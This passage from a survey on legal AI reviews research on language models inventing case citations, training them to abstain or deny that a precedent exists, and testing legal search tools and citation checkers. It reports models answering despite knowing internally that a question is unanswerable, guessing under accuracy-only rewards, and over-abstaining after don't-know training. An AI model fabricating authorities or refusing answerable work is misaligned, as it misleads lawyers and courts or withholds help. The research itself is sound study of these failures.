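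Their main proposal is to write the scoring rule into each question, so that a model can adjust to it. Even without the safeguard, stating a one-point penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But when the stated penalty was three or nine points, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. The 2026 paper therefore calls them strongly overconfident.

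The threshold rule works only if a model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time will answer despite a penalty of nine, and will lose 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 = 3 points per question on average. Alrajeh's models stated at least 80 per cent confidence in most of their false citations, so a penalty of three would often not have prevented them. Using such penalties as rewards during training might make a model's confidence more accurate, which a line in the prompt cannot do.

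Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users also rarely specify how confident a model should be before it answers. "Name one case" could come from a student looking for ideas or a lawyer about to file a brief, and an invented case would harm the lawyer far more. A model usually has to infer the stakes from the conversation.

### Models that can search

A model that can look up 925 F.3d 1339 does not need to have memorised what is there. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis covers models with search tools, and their first inequality does hold for any model. But a model that can check citations can tell valid ones from invalid ones, which lowers its error rate on the Is-It-Valid test, so the minimum error rate set by the inequality may be very low. The singleton result limits only what a model can learn from its training examples.

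Search weakens the argument about scoring less, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. Some questions, such as the date of a birthday that nobody has published, will remain unanswerable however good the search is.

Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots reject invented things, probably because the search returned no matches. They expect search to help less with rare things, because it may return a few pages that the model then misreads. Searches in languages other than English may miss things that exist, so that a model declines when it should answer. Some hospitals and government agencies cannot allow outside searches.

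### "There is none" as a separate fact

In the theory, "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to every question, whereas "there is none" is a claim that can be false. In the part on singletons, each question also has exactly one right answer besides "I don't know", so that part does not cover a demand for a precedent that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues themselves call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy".

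Right-or-wrong scoring does not necessarily discourage a model from saying that no precedent exists. If a test includes questions with no precedent and accepts "there is none" as the right answer, a model that thinks this is 70 per cent likely will score higher on average by saying so than by naming a case with a 10 per cent chance of being right. But in tests such as SimpleQA every question has an answer, so a model never gains by denying that one exists. Adding unanswerable questions would fix this, but it would also reward guessing "there is none", and a lawyer who believed a wrong guess might abandon a good argument.

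A penalty for errors can apply to saying that no case exists as well as to naming one. A model that recalls no case can be more confident that none exists if it would probably have recalled one. With the figures used earlier for empty searches (a 50 per cent chance that a suitable case exists and a 90 per cent chance of finding it if it does), a model that recalls nothing can be 91 per cent confident that there is none, which is just enough to say so under a penalty of nine. If it would recall an existing case only 30 per cent of the time, as might be true of an obscure trial court ruling, its confidence is 59 per cent. It should then say there is no case under a penalty of one, but say "I don't know" under a penalty of three.

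To apply this rule, a model needs to estimate how much of a subject it knows, much as Mazor's shopper needs to check that their nose works. Jung and Gonen's results suggest that models are poor at making this estimate, since they respond to rare things much as they do to nonexistent ones.

Some models can still deny that a thing exists when asked directly. Jung and Gonen asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, at its low reasoning setting, about events, works and places they had invented. When they asked whether each one existed, the model accepted only 4.7 per cent as real. When they asked where it was or where it had happened, the model treated 80.4 per cent as real. It evidently had a basis for doubt in most of those cases but did not express any in response to the second question. Jung and Gonen did not test this model on rare things that do exist, so its denials may partly reflect a general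 tendency to answer no.

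## Training models to say that no precedent exists

Prompting a model to express uncertainty works only some of the time. For example, telling Mistral not to guess barely changed its answers. Training might make a model more consistent about admitting that no precedent exists, however the prompt is worded. No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot specifically to do this, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

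### Teaching a model to judge legal answers

Franzone, Noël and colleagues come closest to training a model to say that no precedent exists in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They trained reward models, which score other models' answers. Developers can train a chatbot to write answers that score highly, so if a reward model scores an invented answer higher than an honest abstention, the chatbot will learn to invent answers.

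In preference training, a model receives two answers to the same question, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. The model can then act as a judge, because whichever answer it assigns a higher probability is the one it prefers.

The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each has a supporting passage in the Victorian Criminal Charge Book, a guide for judges. For each question, the researchers prepared six sets of passages. Three sets each contained the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors, and the researchers excluded all passages on the supporting passage's topic from these sets in case a neighbouring passage revealed the answer.

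Four open models responded to every question in each set, producing 2,400 responses. Another model labelled each response as an attempt or an abstention. It also labelled whether the passages supported each attempt and whether the attempt was correct and complete.

The researchers then compared the answers in pairs. An abstention beat any attempt, even a correct one, if the supporting passage was missing, but lost to an attempt if the passage was there. Between two attempts, support from the passages counted first, then correctness, then completeness. After discarding ties, they had 1,220 pairs. An abstention beat an attempt in 347 of them, an attempt beat a needless abstention in 610, and one attempt beat another in 263.

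Abstentions in the pairs were about 11 tokens long and attempted answers about 100, so a model could learn to judge by length instead of evidence. The usual scoring method makes this worse because it sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so each extra token lowers the total. Franzone and colleagues therefore rewrote abstentions and rejected answers to bring them closer in length to good answers. On the legal test, they also scored answers by their average log-probability per token.

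The table shows how often one model, Ministral-8B, preferred the better answer in the legal test. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The "general" pairs come from an existing set unrelated to law.

| Training pairs | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal | 61.9% |
| General | 67.6% |
| Legal and general | 66.0% |
| Legal, balanced for length | 81.8% |
| Legal, balanced for length, and general | 84.9% |

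The best version gained 25.6 points, but that probably overstates the improvement. The 280 test pairs come from only 20 questions, and the researchers rewrote the test pairs in the same way as the balanced training pairs, which favours models trained on those pairs.

The results on the general test are more reassuring. When the documents did not contain the answer, Ministral-8B preferred the abstention in 30 per cent of pairs before training and 78 per cent afterwards. When the documents did contain the answer, its preference for the attempt also rose, from 74 to 93 per cent, so it had not simply learned to favour abstaining.

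Including the bad answers in training seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers trained a copy only to imitate the better answer in each pair, it improved by 1.9 points on 156 of the legal test pairs, compared with 35.3 for preference training. A developer who collects only examples of good abstentions may therefore get little benefit from them.

Franzone and colleagues also tested their models on American law. Ministral-8B improved from 54.2 to 70.4 per cent on yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, and from 56.4 to 60.7 per cent on 117 bar exam questions, though the second gain is well within the margin of error. On the housing test, the untrained model chose "yes" almost every time, while the trained one was right on 61 per cent of the "yes" questions and 74 per cent of the "no" questions. Two larger models gained less than three points. Both tests always supplied the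 supporting passage and compared a right answer with a wrong one, so they don't show whether the preference for honest abstention carries over to another country's law.

The biggest limitation is that these models only judge answers. The researchers did not test whether the models write better answers, and did not use their scores to train a chatbot. Preferring an abstention that is already written is also easier than producing one when a user is demanding a case.

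A typical abstention is a statement that the provided context is insufficient to answer the question, which is close to reporting that a search found nothing. That statement remains true even if another passage in the same book settles the point, so training on it doesn't teach a model when to claim that no authority exists.

### Separate rewards for errors and abstentions

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compares this with a two-level reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

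The difference between the two-level and three-level rewards matters most when a model doesn't know the answer. If its attempts at a question are all wrong answers or abstentions, the two-level reward gives them the same score and the model learns nothing, while the three-level reward makes abstaining more likely. Wei and colleagues found that when some of the attempts were right, abstaining became less common during training, which is also what a developer would want.

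The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on one set of general-knowledge questions and tested them on four. The table gives the average closed-book results. "Don't-know labels" refers to an older method, in which the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and trained the model to reply "I don't know" if none was right.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
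|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Don't-know labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Don't-know labels | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
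| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-level reward almost eliminated abstention and increased the number of wrong answers. With the three-level reward, Llama's rate of wrong answers was 42.8 points lower than with the two-level reward, and its rate of right answers was 5.7 points lower. Someone looking for a case to cite in court is clearly better off with the model trained on the three-level reward.

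Training on don't-know labels made Llama decline about as often as the three-level reward did, but much less selectively, and it got far fewer questions right. The damage also spread to other subjects. On grade-school mathematics problems, a model trained this way abstained 91.3 per cent of the time and got 2.4 per cent right. The original model got 83.0 per cent right, and the model trained with the three-level reward got 84.6 per cent.

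Rewarding models for abstaining can have a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to half a point, a model had to be more than 75 per cent confident, rather than 50, for answering to be the better choice. On one test, in which Llama had documents to consult, wrong answers fell by 3.6 percentage points, but right answers fell by 6.1.

### Whether the gain comes from knowing when to stop

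A model that makes fewer errors after such training may recognise its own ignorance better, or it may know more answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two possibilities by comparing TruthRL with a safeguard that leaves the model unchanged, samples several answers, and withholds the answer when the samples disagree in meaning. They set the safeguard to answer the same share of questions as TruthRL.

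On average, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3 per cent of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6 per cent of those that the safeguard declined. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, because training had improved its answers. As a rough measure of needless abstention, about one in six of TruthRL's refusals were on questions that the original model would have got right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore propose training a model only to answer correctly, then adding a separate program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. This method did slightly better than TruthRL when both answered the same share of questions. Its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. Its practical advantage is that a user can change the threshold for answering after training, as with Demir's decision models.

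They also report that changing the abstention reward hardly affected how many questions a TruthRL model answered. But in Wei and colleagues' own test, abstentions rose from 15 to 34 per cent as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.5. It is therefore unclear how well a developer can adjust a model's caution this way.

A safeguard added after training can keep a doubtful precedent from reaching the user, which amounts to admitting ignorance, but it can't inform the user that no such precedent exists.

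### Rewards for honest confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state its confidence with every answer instead of choosing whether to abstain. If *q* is the stated confidence, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*². A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model stated 90 per cent confidence, but only −0.01 if it stated 10 per cent. The model gets the highest average score by giving its most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right.

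They called the method RLCR and trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs in a third of the questions and both in another third. Ordinary training for accuracy left an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. RLCR cut the gap to 3 points, with accuracy of 62.1 per cent compared with 63.0 after ordinary training. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with RLCR and 46 with ordinary training. A 21-point gap is still too large for a lawyer to take the model's percentages literally.

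Under this reward, a model never earns more by declining to name a case. If the chance of being right is *p* and the model states it honestly, its average reward is *p*², which is above zero whenever *p* is. A model trained this way could name a doubtful case and add that it is 10 per cent confident. That answer is honest, but someone may cite the case in a brief and leave out the percentage.

Others have had trouble getting the method to work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt with Qwen3-14B in which stated confidence stayed between 91 and 93 per cent while accuracy varied between 69 and 81 per cent. The runs were lightly tuned, so they show only that calibration was not easy to achieve. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests this is because training can reward only the confidence levels a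 model already produces. If a model almost never writes "20 per cent", training has few chances to reward it for expressing low confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), the user sets a confidence target in the prompt, such as 90 per cent, and the model should answer only if it is at least that likely to be right. The penalty for an error rises with the target, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. An earlier attempt at this failed because the model behaved the same whatever the target.

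He and colleagues traced the failure to a step in the training method that divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question are wrong and half are abstentions. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the rewards are −1 and 0. If the penalty is 9, they are −9 and 0. After the method subtracts the average and divides by the spread, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the size of the penalty has no effect. The researchers removed the division and scaled the rewards so that large penalties would not destabilise training.

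This partly worked. As the accuracy target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. That was still below the 90 per cent target.

It did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, where its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 points and it would have scored higher by never answering. A request for an obscure court decision is much more like these questions than like the mathematics problems on which the method worked best. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which confidence training can do less to correct.

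### Why reasoning training can make abstention worse

Most reinforcement learning on reasoning models has instead aimed to get more mathematics and science problems right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this training can make models worse at declining to answer. The benchmark combines 20 sets of questions, some of them unanswerable because information is missing, a premise is false or nobody knows the answer. On average, two reasoning models recognised 24 per cent fewer of the unanswerable questions than the ordinary models they were built from, and they did worse even in mathematics and science.

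The models often made up the missing information. Doubt appeared more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so they sometimes noticed something was wrong and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally recognize that a problem has no solution but don't say so.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the 24 per cent figure rests on only two pairs of models. But Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a series of models released after each stage of the same training process, and found that abstention got worse at the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Merely asking a model to reason step by step seems to have a much smaller effect. In *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of existing abstention methods by 2.6 per cent on average.

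*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with six families of models. The reasoning versions again did worse at abstaining relative to answering, even with a warning in the prompt that information might be missing. They typically identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on towards an answer.

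The same researchers showed that further reinforcement learning can repair the damage. They trained four reasoning models on a mixture of about 60 per cent unanswerable and 40 per cent answerable questions. Rewarding only correct responses, with abstention counted as correct on unanswerable questions, improved abstention but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 2 points. Their preferred reward also penalised reasoning that continued after the model had detected that a question was unanswerable. It improved abstention by about 15 per cent on average, lowered accuracy by about 3 points and made the reasoning 44 per cent shorter.

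This helps to reconcile AbstentionBench with TruthRL. Reinforcement learning teaches models to answer everything when every training question has an answer or when abstaining scores no better than an error, but it does not do so inherently. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) similarly found that what a model learns to distinguish affects abstention more than model size does.

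In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) take the AbstentionBench result as a sign that people without lawyers could encounter more legal hallucinations as models improve at reasoning. The danger is real, since these users often leave out important facts. But the trend Lou and Shin describe depends on developers continuing to train models without unanswerable questions, and AbstentionBench did not test requests for case law.

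AbstentionBench also counts "I don't know", a request for more detail and an explanation that the question rests on a mistake equally as abstentions. A model could therefore score well without learning when to say that something does not exist.

### What developers report

System cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, give a partial view of how this works in commercial chatbots. In a June 2026 card, Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. But a newer model is not necessarily more likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that on closed-book factual questions the model abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

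OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5, counts false claims in ordinary conversations. With web browsing on, 4.5 per cent of the claims made by GPT-5's thinking version were wrong, compared with 12.7 per cent for the older o3. A model can reduce its errors just by saying less, so the chart's average number of correct claims per response is a useful check. It fell from 7.7 for o3 to 7.2 for GPT-5's thinking version.

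None of these measures shows how often a model correctly reports that something does not exist, or how often it denies something real. A company could improve its scores on all of them and still have a chatbot that wrongly tells lawyers no authority supports their argument.

### When each answer pays

A reward could score "there is no such case" separately from "I don't know". Suppose a user asks for a decision that ordered a landlord to let a tenant keep bees. The model earns 1 point for citing a real case that fits, 1 point for correctly saying that none exists, and 0 for saying "I don't know". It loses 3 points for a false citation or a false denial. If a citation or denial has probability *p* of being correct, its average reward is 4*p* − 3, so under the scoring rule described earlier, the model should give one only when it is more than 75 per cent confident.

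The percentages in this table are invented. The remainder in each row is the chance that a suitable case exists but is not the one the model would cite.

| The model's position | Chance its case is real and fits | Chance none exists | Reward for citing | Reward for "none exists" | Reward for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It probably recalls a real case | 90% | 5% | 0.6 | −2.8 | 0 |
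| Probably no case exists | 2% | 90% | −2.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| It can't tell | 30% | 40% | −1.8 | −1.4 | 0 |

Each of the three answers scores highest in one row. Without penalties, the model in the last row would do best by claiming that no case exists, because a 40 per cent chance of a point is better than a 30 per cent chance or a guaranteed zero. Under TruthRL's reward, a model in the middle row would have nothing to gain from claiming that no case exists, because declining scores zero whether or not one does.

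The two penalties need not be equal. A false citation can bring sanctions, but the other side will probably look it up. A false denial may lead a lawyer to drop a good argument, and nobody may notice. A developer who worried more about false denials could set the penalty for them at 9, so that claiming absence would raise the model's expected score only when its confidence was above 90 per cent.

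### Finding questions with no answer

To apply these rewards, a developer needs to know which answer is true. A real case is easy to confirm, but rewarding "none exists" requires questions for which somebody has established that there is no case. The experiments above used several kinds of unanswerable question, most of which do not meet that requirement.

One way to make unanswerable questions is to remove information from answerable ones. Franzone and colleagues took away the supporting passage, Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs, and Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the background to mathematics problems. This takes little work, and because each altered question can be paired with its original, answerable version, a model has more difficulty picking out the unanswerable ones from their wording. But removing information establishes only that the answer is missing from the material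 supplied. The model should therefore learn to say that these documents do not contain the answer, because "no such case exists" would be false.

The choice of distractors also affects how often models abstain. In Franzone and colleagues' data, the four models correctly abstained 95 per cent of the time when the substitute passages were random, but only about 74 per cent when a search program had picked passages similar to the question. Training on random passages would mostly teach a model to spot irrelevant text, but a lawyer's unsuccessful search usually returns cases that look relevant.

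Another method is to sample many answers and see whether the model ever gets one right, as Wei and colleagues did for their don't-know labels. If the model gets a question wrong 256 times, it probably doesn't know the answer, but the answer still exists. Such questions can be used to train the model to say "I don't know", but using them to train it to say "there is none" would be harmful. The labels also go out of date as training changes what the model can answer. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is why an extra reward for abstaining on such questions did not improve TruthRL.

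Questions with a false premise come closer, because the premise is known to be untrue. Kirichenko and colleagues included such questions in AbstentionBench, which Tsvilodub and colleagues drew on for their training mixture. But their reward accepted any abstention, so "I don't know" earned as much as a correct denial. AbstentionBench also has questions that nobody can answer, which can teach a model to say that the answer is unknown, but not that something does not exist.

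Complete records make it easy to establish that something does not exist. A legal code has no articles numbered beyond its last one, and no Supreme Court ruling has overruled the decisions in Dahl and colleagues' sample that still stand. Each of these examples can be paired with a real counterpart, such as a decision that the court did overrule. But such questions cover a narrow range. A model might learn to deny that articles with high numbers exist without learning anything about whether a court has ever ruled on tenants' bees.

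If too many training questions have no precedent, a model can learn to say "none exists" whenever it recalls nothing, even if every label is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 training questions have a precedent, and that the model can recall the right case for 40 of them. It recalls nothing for the other 60, 50 of which have no precedent. Saying "none exists" for all 60 would be right 83 per cent of the time and would earn an average of 0.33 points under the rewards above, so training would encourage it.

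Now suppose that lawyers use the model and that 90 of every 100 requests have a real precedent. If it again recalls four cases in five, it recalls nothing for 28 requests, and a precedent exists for 18 of them. If it still answered those 28 requests by saying that no precedent exists, it would be wrong 64 per cent of the time and lose an average of 1.57 points per answer. It would deny that real cases exist because it had learned how often cases were missing from its training questions.

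A developer could avoid this by making the training mixture resemble real requests, but nobody knows how often users demand a precedent that does not exist. The proportion probably varies by type of user. A lawyer researching a routine motion will usually ask about something courts have decided many times, while someone who writes "name one time this happened" in an argument may be asking because they believe nobody can answer.

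## Tests of legal search tools and citation checkers

A chatbot that can look up cases depends less on its ability to detect gaps in its knowledge. Legal database companies have promoted retrieval for this reason. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and in early 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations in a Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". Researchers have since tested such tools, along with programs that check citations in finished documents.

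### Commercial tools in 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) reported the first independent test in *Hallucination-Free?*. They put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before running them, so they could not choose questions afterwards to make the tools look bad. They marked every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations.

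Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17 per cent of questions, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. GPT-4 without search did worse than these tools, so retrieval probably helped. The 17 per cent figure makes Ask Practical Law AI look more reliable than it was, because 62 per cent of its answers were incomplete and about half of the complete ones were hallucinated.

Most of the examples in Magesh and colleagues' paper involve real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision, for the rule that a lender who takes over the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, but the court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented one California decision as good law and supported this by citing the case that had overturned it. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional,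 Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided.

Like Judge Elrod, Magesh and colleagues consider such errors harder to spot than invented cases and argue that they may therefore be more dangerous. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had the same experience with the Westlaw and Lexis tools, which often cited cases for principles that the cases do not stand for. Outright invention still occurred, as when Westlaw's tool made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

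The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare them with the answers. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20 per cent of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the retrieved documents were relevant. Better retrieval would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

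Twenty-two of the questions had a false premise, and some of these were requests for a precedent that does not exist. One was for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. The tools were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other kind. When asked for a case showing that government negligence can violate due process, Lexis+ AI correctly answered that it cannot and cited case law. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of the false-premise questions. The results are encouraging, but 22 questions is a small sample, and the sunlight premise is easy to reject without a legal database.

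### Newer tools

These results describe the products as of spring 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that they do not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* reports that the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in *U.S. v. Farris* in April 2026. Demir mentions an October 2026 case in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Neither incident shows how often the tools make errors.

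Independent tests are scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that they appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each covers particular tools and tasks. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. The AI products were more accurate than the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Some of them also reported that they could not find the right documents and explained why the available sources did not support an answer. However, none of the market leaders took part, according to Legal Technology's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

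*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compared survey tools from Westlaw and Lexis with STARA, a research system that some of the team had helped to build. The test covered statutes rather than cases, with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given American state has a given unemployment insurance law.

Precision is the share of a tool's reported laws that exist, and it falls when the tool invents laws. Recall is the share of existing laws that the tool reports, and it falls when the tool misses some.

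| Tool | Correct answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools made opposite kinds of errors. For example, when asked whether a state can recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes for Alaska and cited unrelated sections of the state's code, while Lexis+ AI left out Alabama, which does have such a law. Neither tool was much more accurate than answering "yes" every time, which would have been right for about half of the questions.

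Westlaw's true score may be somewhat higher, partly because the answer key was incomplete. US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months a year compiling it, but on one question they missed five states with relevant laws or programmes that STARA found. After correcting for such omissions, Afane and colleagues put STARA's accuracy at 92 per cent. They did not recheck the commercial tools' answers in the same way, and they had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit.

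Research systems also hallucinate. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, paired two search programs with four language models and asked them about the GDPR and a national civil code. Between 8 and 48 per cent of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, depending on the system and the law. The search program made a large difference. On the GDPR, GPT-5 hallucinated in 20 per cent of its answers with one program and 36 per cent with the other. The exact rates are doubtful, because a stricter count that should include only claims the evidence contradicts was sometimes higher than the full count.

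Das and colleagues also found high hallucination rates on false-premise questions written by people, but Magesh and colleagues found that tools often corrected false premises. Neither result settles how a search tool responds when a user demands a nonexistent case. A false premise such as sunlight theft is easy to reject, but a more believable one may not be.

### How an automated checker works

A citation checker has a narrower task than a research tool because someone else has already chosen the citations. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, to test how well AI can do this task. They took 1,000 of the texts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, which are unlikely to contain AI-written errors, and added errors to half of these texts. The other 300 are statements of case holdings that models wrote in an experiment by Dahl and colleagues. Liu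 and colleagues checked these 300 against Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

They created each of their five types of error differently:

- For a nonexistent case, they combined random numbers with the name of a law report that does not exist.
- For a mismatched name, they swapped in the name or reference of another real case.
- For a wrong page, they chose a page between the start of the decision and the correct page.
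- For an altered quotation, a model replaced one or two words with synonyms.
- For misrepresented content, a model changed the stated holding.

The checking agent is a language model that can take up to 30 steps per text. It begins by listing every citation, quotation and holding. At each step it can look up a citation or search by keyword in CourtListener, search the web, open a decision, or search within one. It then updates its list, marking each item as correct, hallucinated or pending.

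With GPT-5 as the model, the agent found 84.4 per cent of the errors in the 390 texts kept for testing. That is its recall. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high, was 55.0 per cent. The formula is F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Solving for precision gives

*P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.408

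This matches the 40.8 per cent that Liu and colleagues report. It means that about 59 of every 100 passages the agent flagged had nothing wrong with them.

False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. If there were a tenth as many errors and the agent raised the same number of false alarms, it would flag about four real errors for every 59 false alarms. Only about 6 per cent of its flags would then be right, and a law clerk might soon stop reading them.

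Anthropic's Claude Code, a commercial agent running the Opus 4.8 model, had the highest F1 score in the study, 68.8 per cent, with precision of 76.1 per cent and recall of 62.8 per cent. It would waste much less of a clerk's time on false alarms but miss more than a third of the errors. Which agent is better depends on whether a person will also check the citations the agent passes.

### Which errors the agents catch

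Recall also varied greatly by type of error. The table shows the percentage of each type that the agent caught with three different models.

| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100.0% | 100.0% | 58.1% |
| Mismatched name | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.1% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% |

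In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain that a database lookup can find the first two types, but finding the others requires the text of the decision. Wrong pages are the hardest to find because free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the decisions the agents opened had no page numbers or no usable text.

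The perfect scores for nonexistent cases come from an easy version of the task, because a made-up law report is enough to show that the citation is fake. The citation for "Varghese" led to a different real case, so it is closer to the mismatched names in this test, all of which GPT-5 also caught.

Decisions held only by Westlaw or Lexis are harder to check. CourtListener could not find 132 of the genuine citations in the test texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 per cent of these, GPT-5 25.0 per cent and Claude Code about 11 per cent. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 from other sources. One was *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, an unpublished South Carolina ruling. The agent marked the citation as correct after a web search found another court's decision that cited it.

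Citations missing from CourtListener account for only a small part of GPT-5's false alarms. The test texts contained roughly 300 errors, so at 40.8 per cent precision the agent must have raised several hundred false alarms, of which only 33 concerned these citations. The test also does not measure how well an agent distinguishes invented Westlaw numbers from genuine ones, because Liu and colleagues left all the missing citations unaltered.

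Agents also had trouble deciding when to stop looking. GPT-5 repeated the same citation lookup in 39.7 per cent of the texts, often after a dead end, and sometimes used up its 30 steps before checking everything. Real briefs would make this worse, because the median text in the test has two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000.

### Checking a claim against a real decision

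*When Citations Mislead*, by Demir and Canbaz, tests whether models can judge if a decision supports a claim when they are given the right decision. Demir and Canbaz had a model write 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court, in the style of the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The decisions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half, and do not mention the subject of the remaining quarter. Seven models each received the whole decision with one claim and had to say which group the claim belonged to.

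Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the seven models, at 97 per cent, and all but one of the others reached at least 90 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because it also extracted the sample claims on which the test claims were modelled. Overall, the models accepted as supported 15.4 per cent of claims with no basis in the decision, compared with 4.3 per cent of claims that the decision contradicted. Llama 3.3 70B accepted almost half of the claims with no basis.

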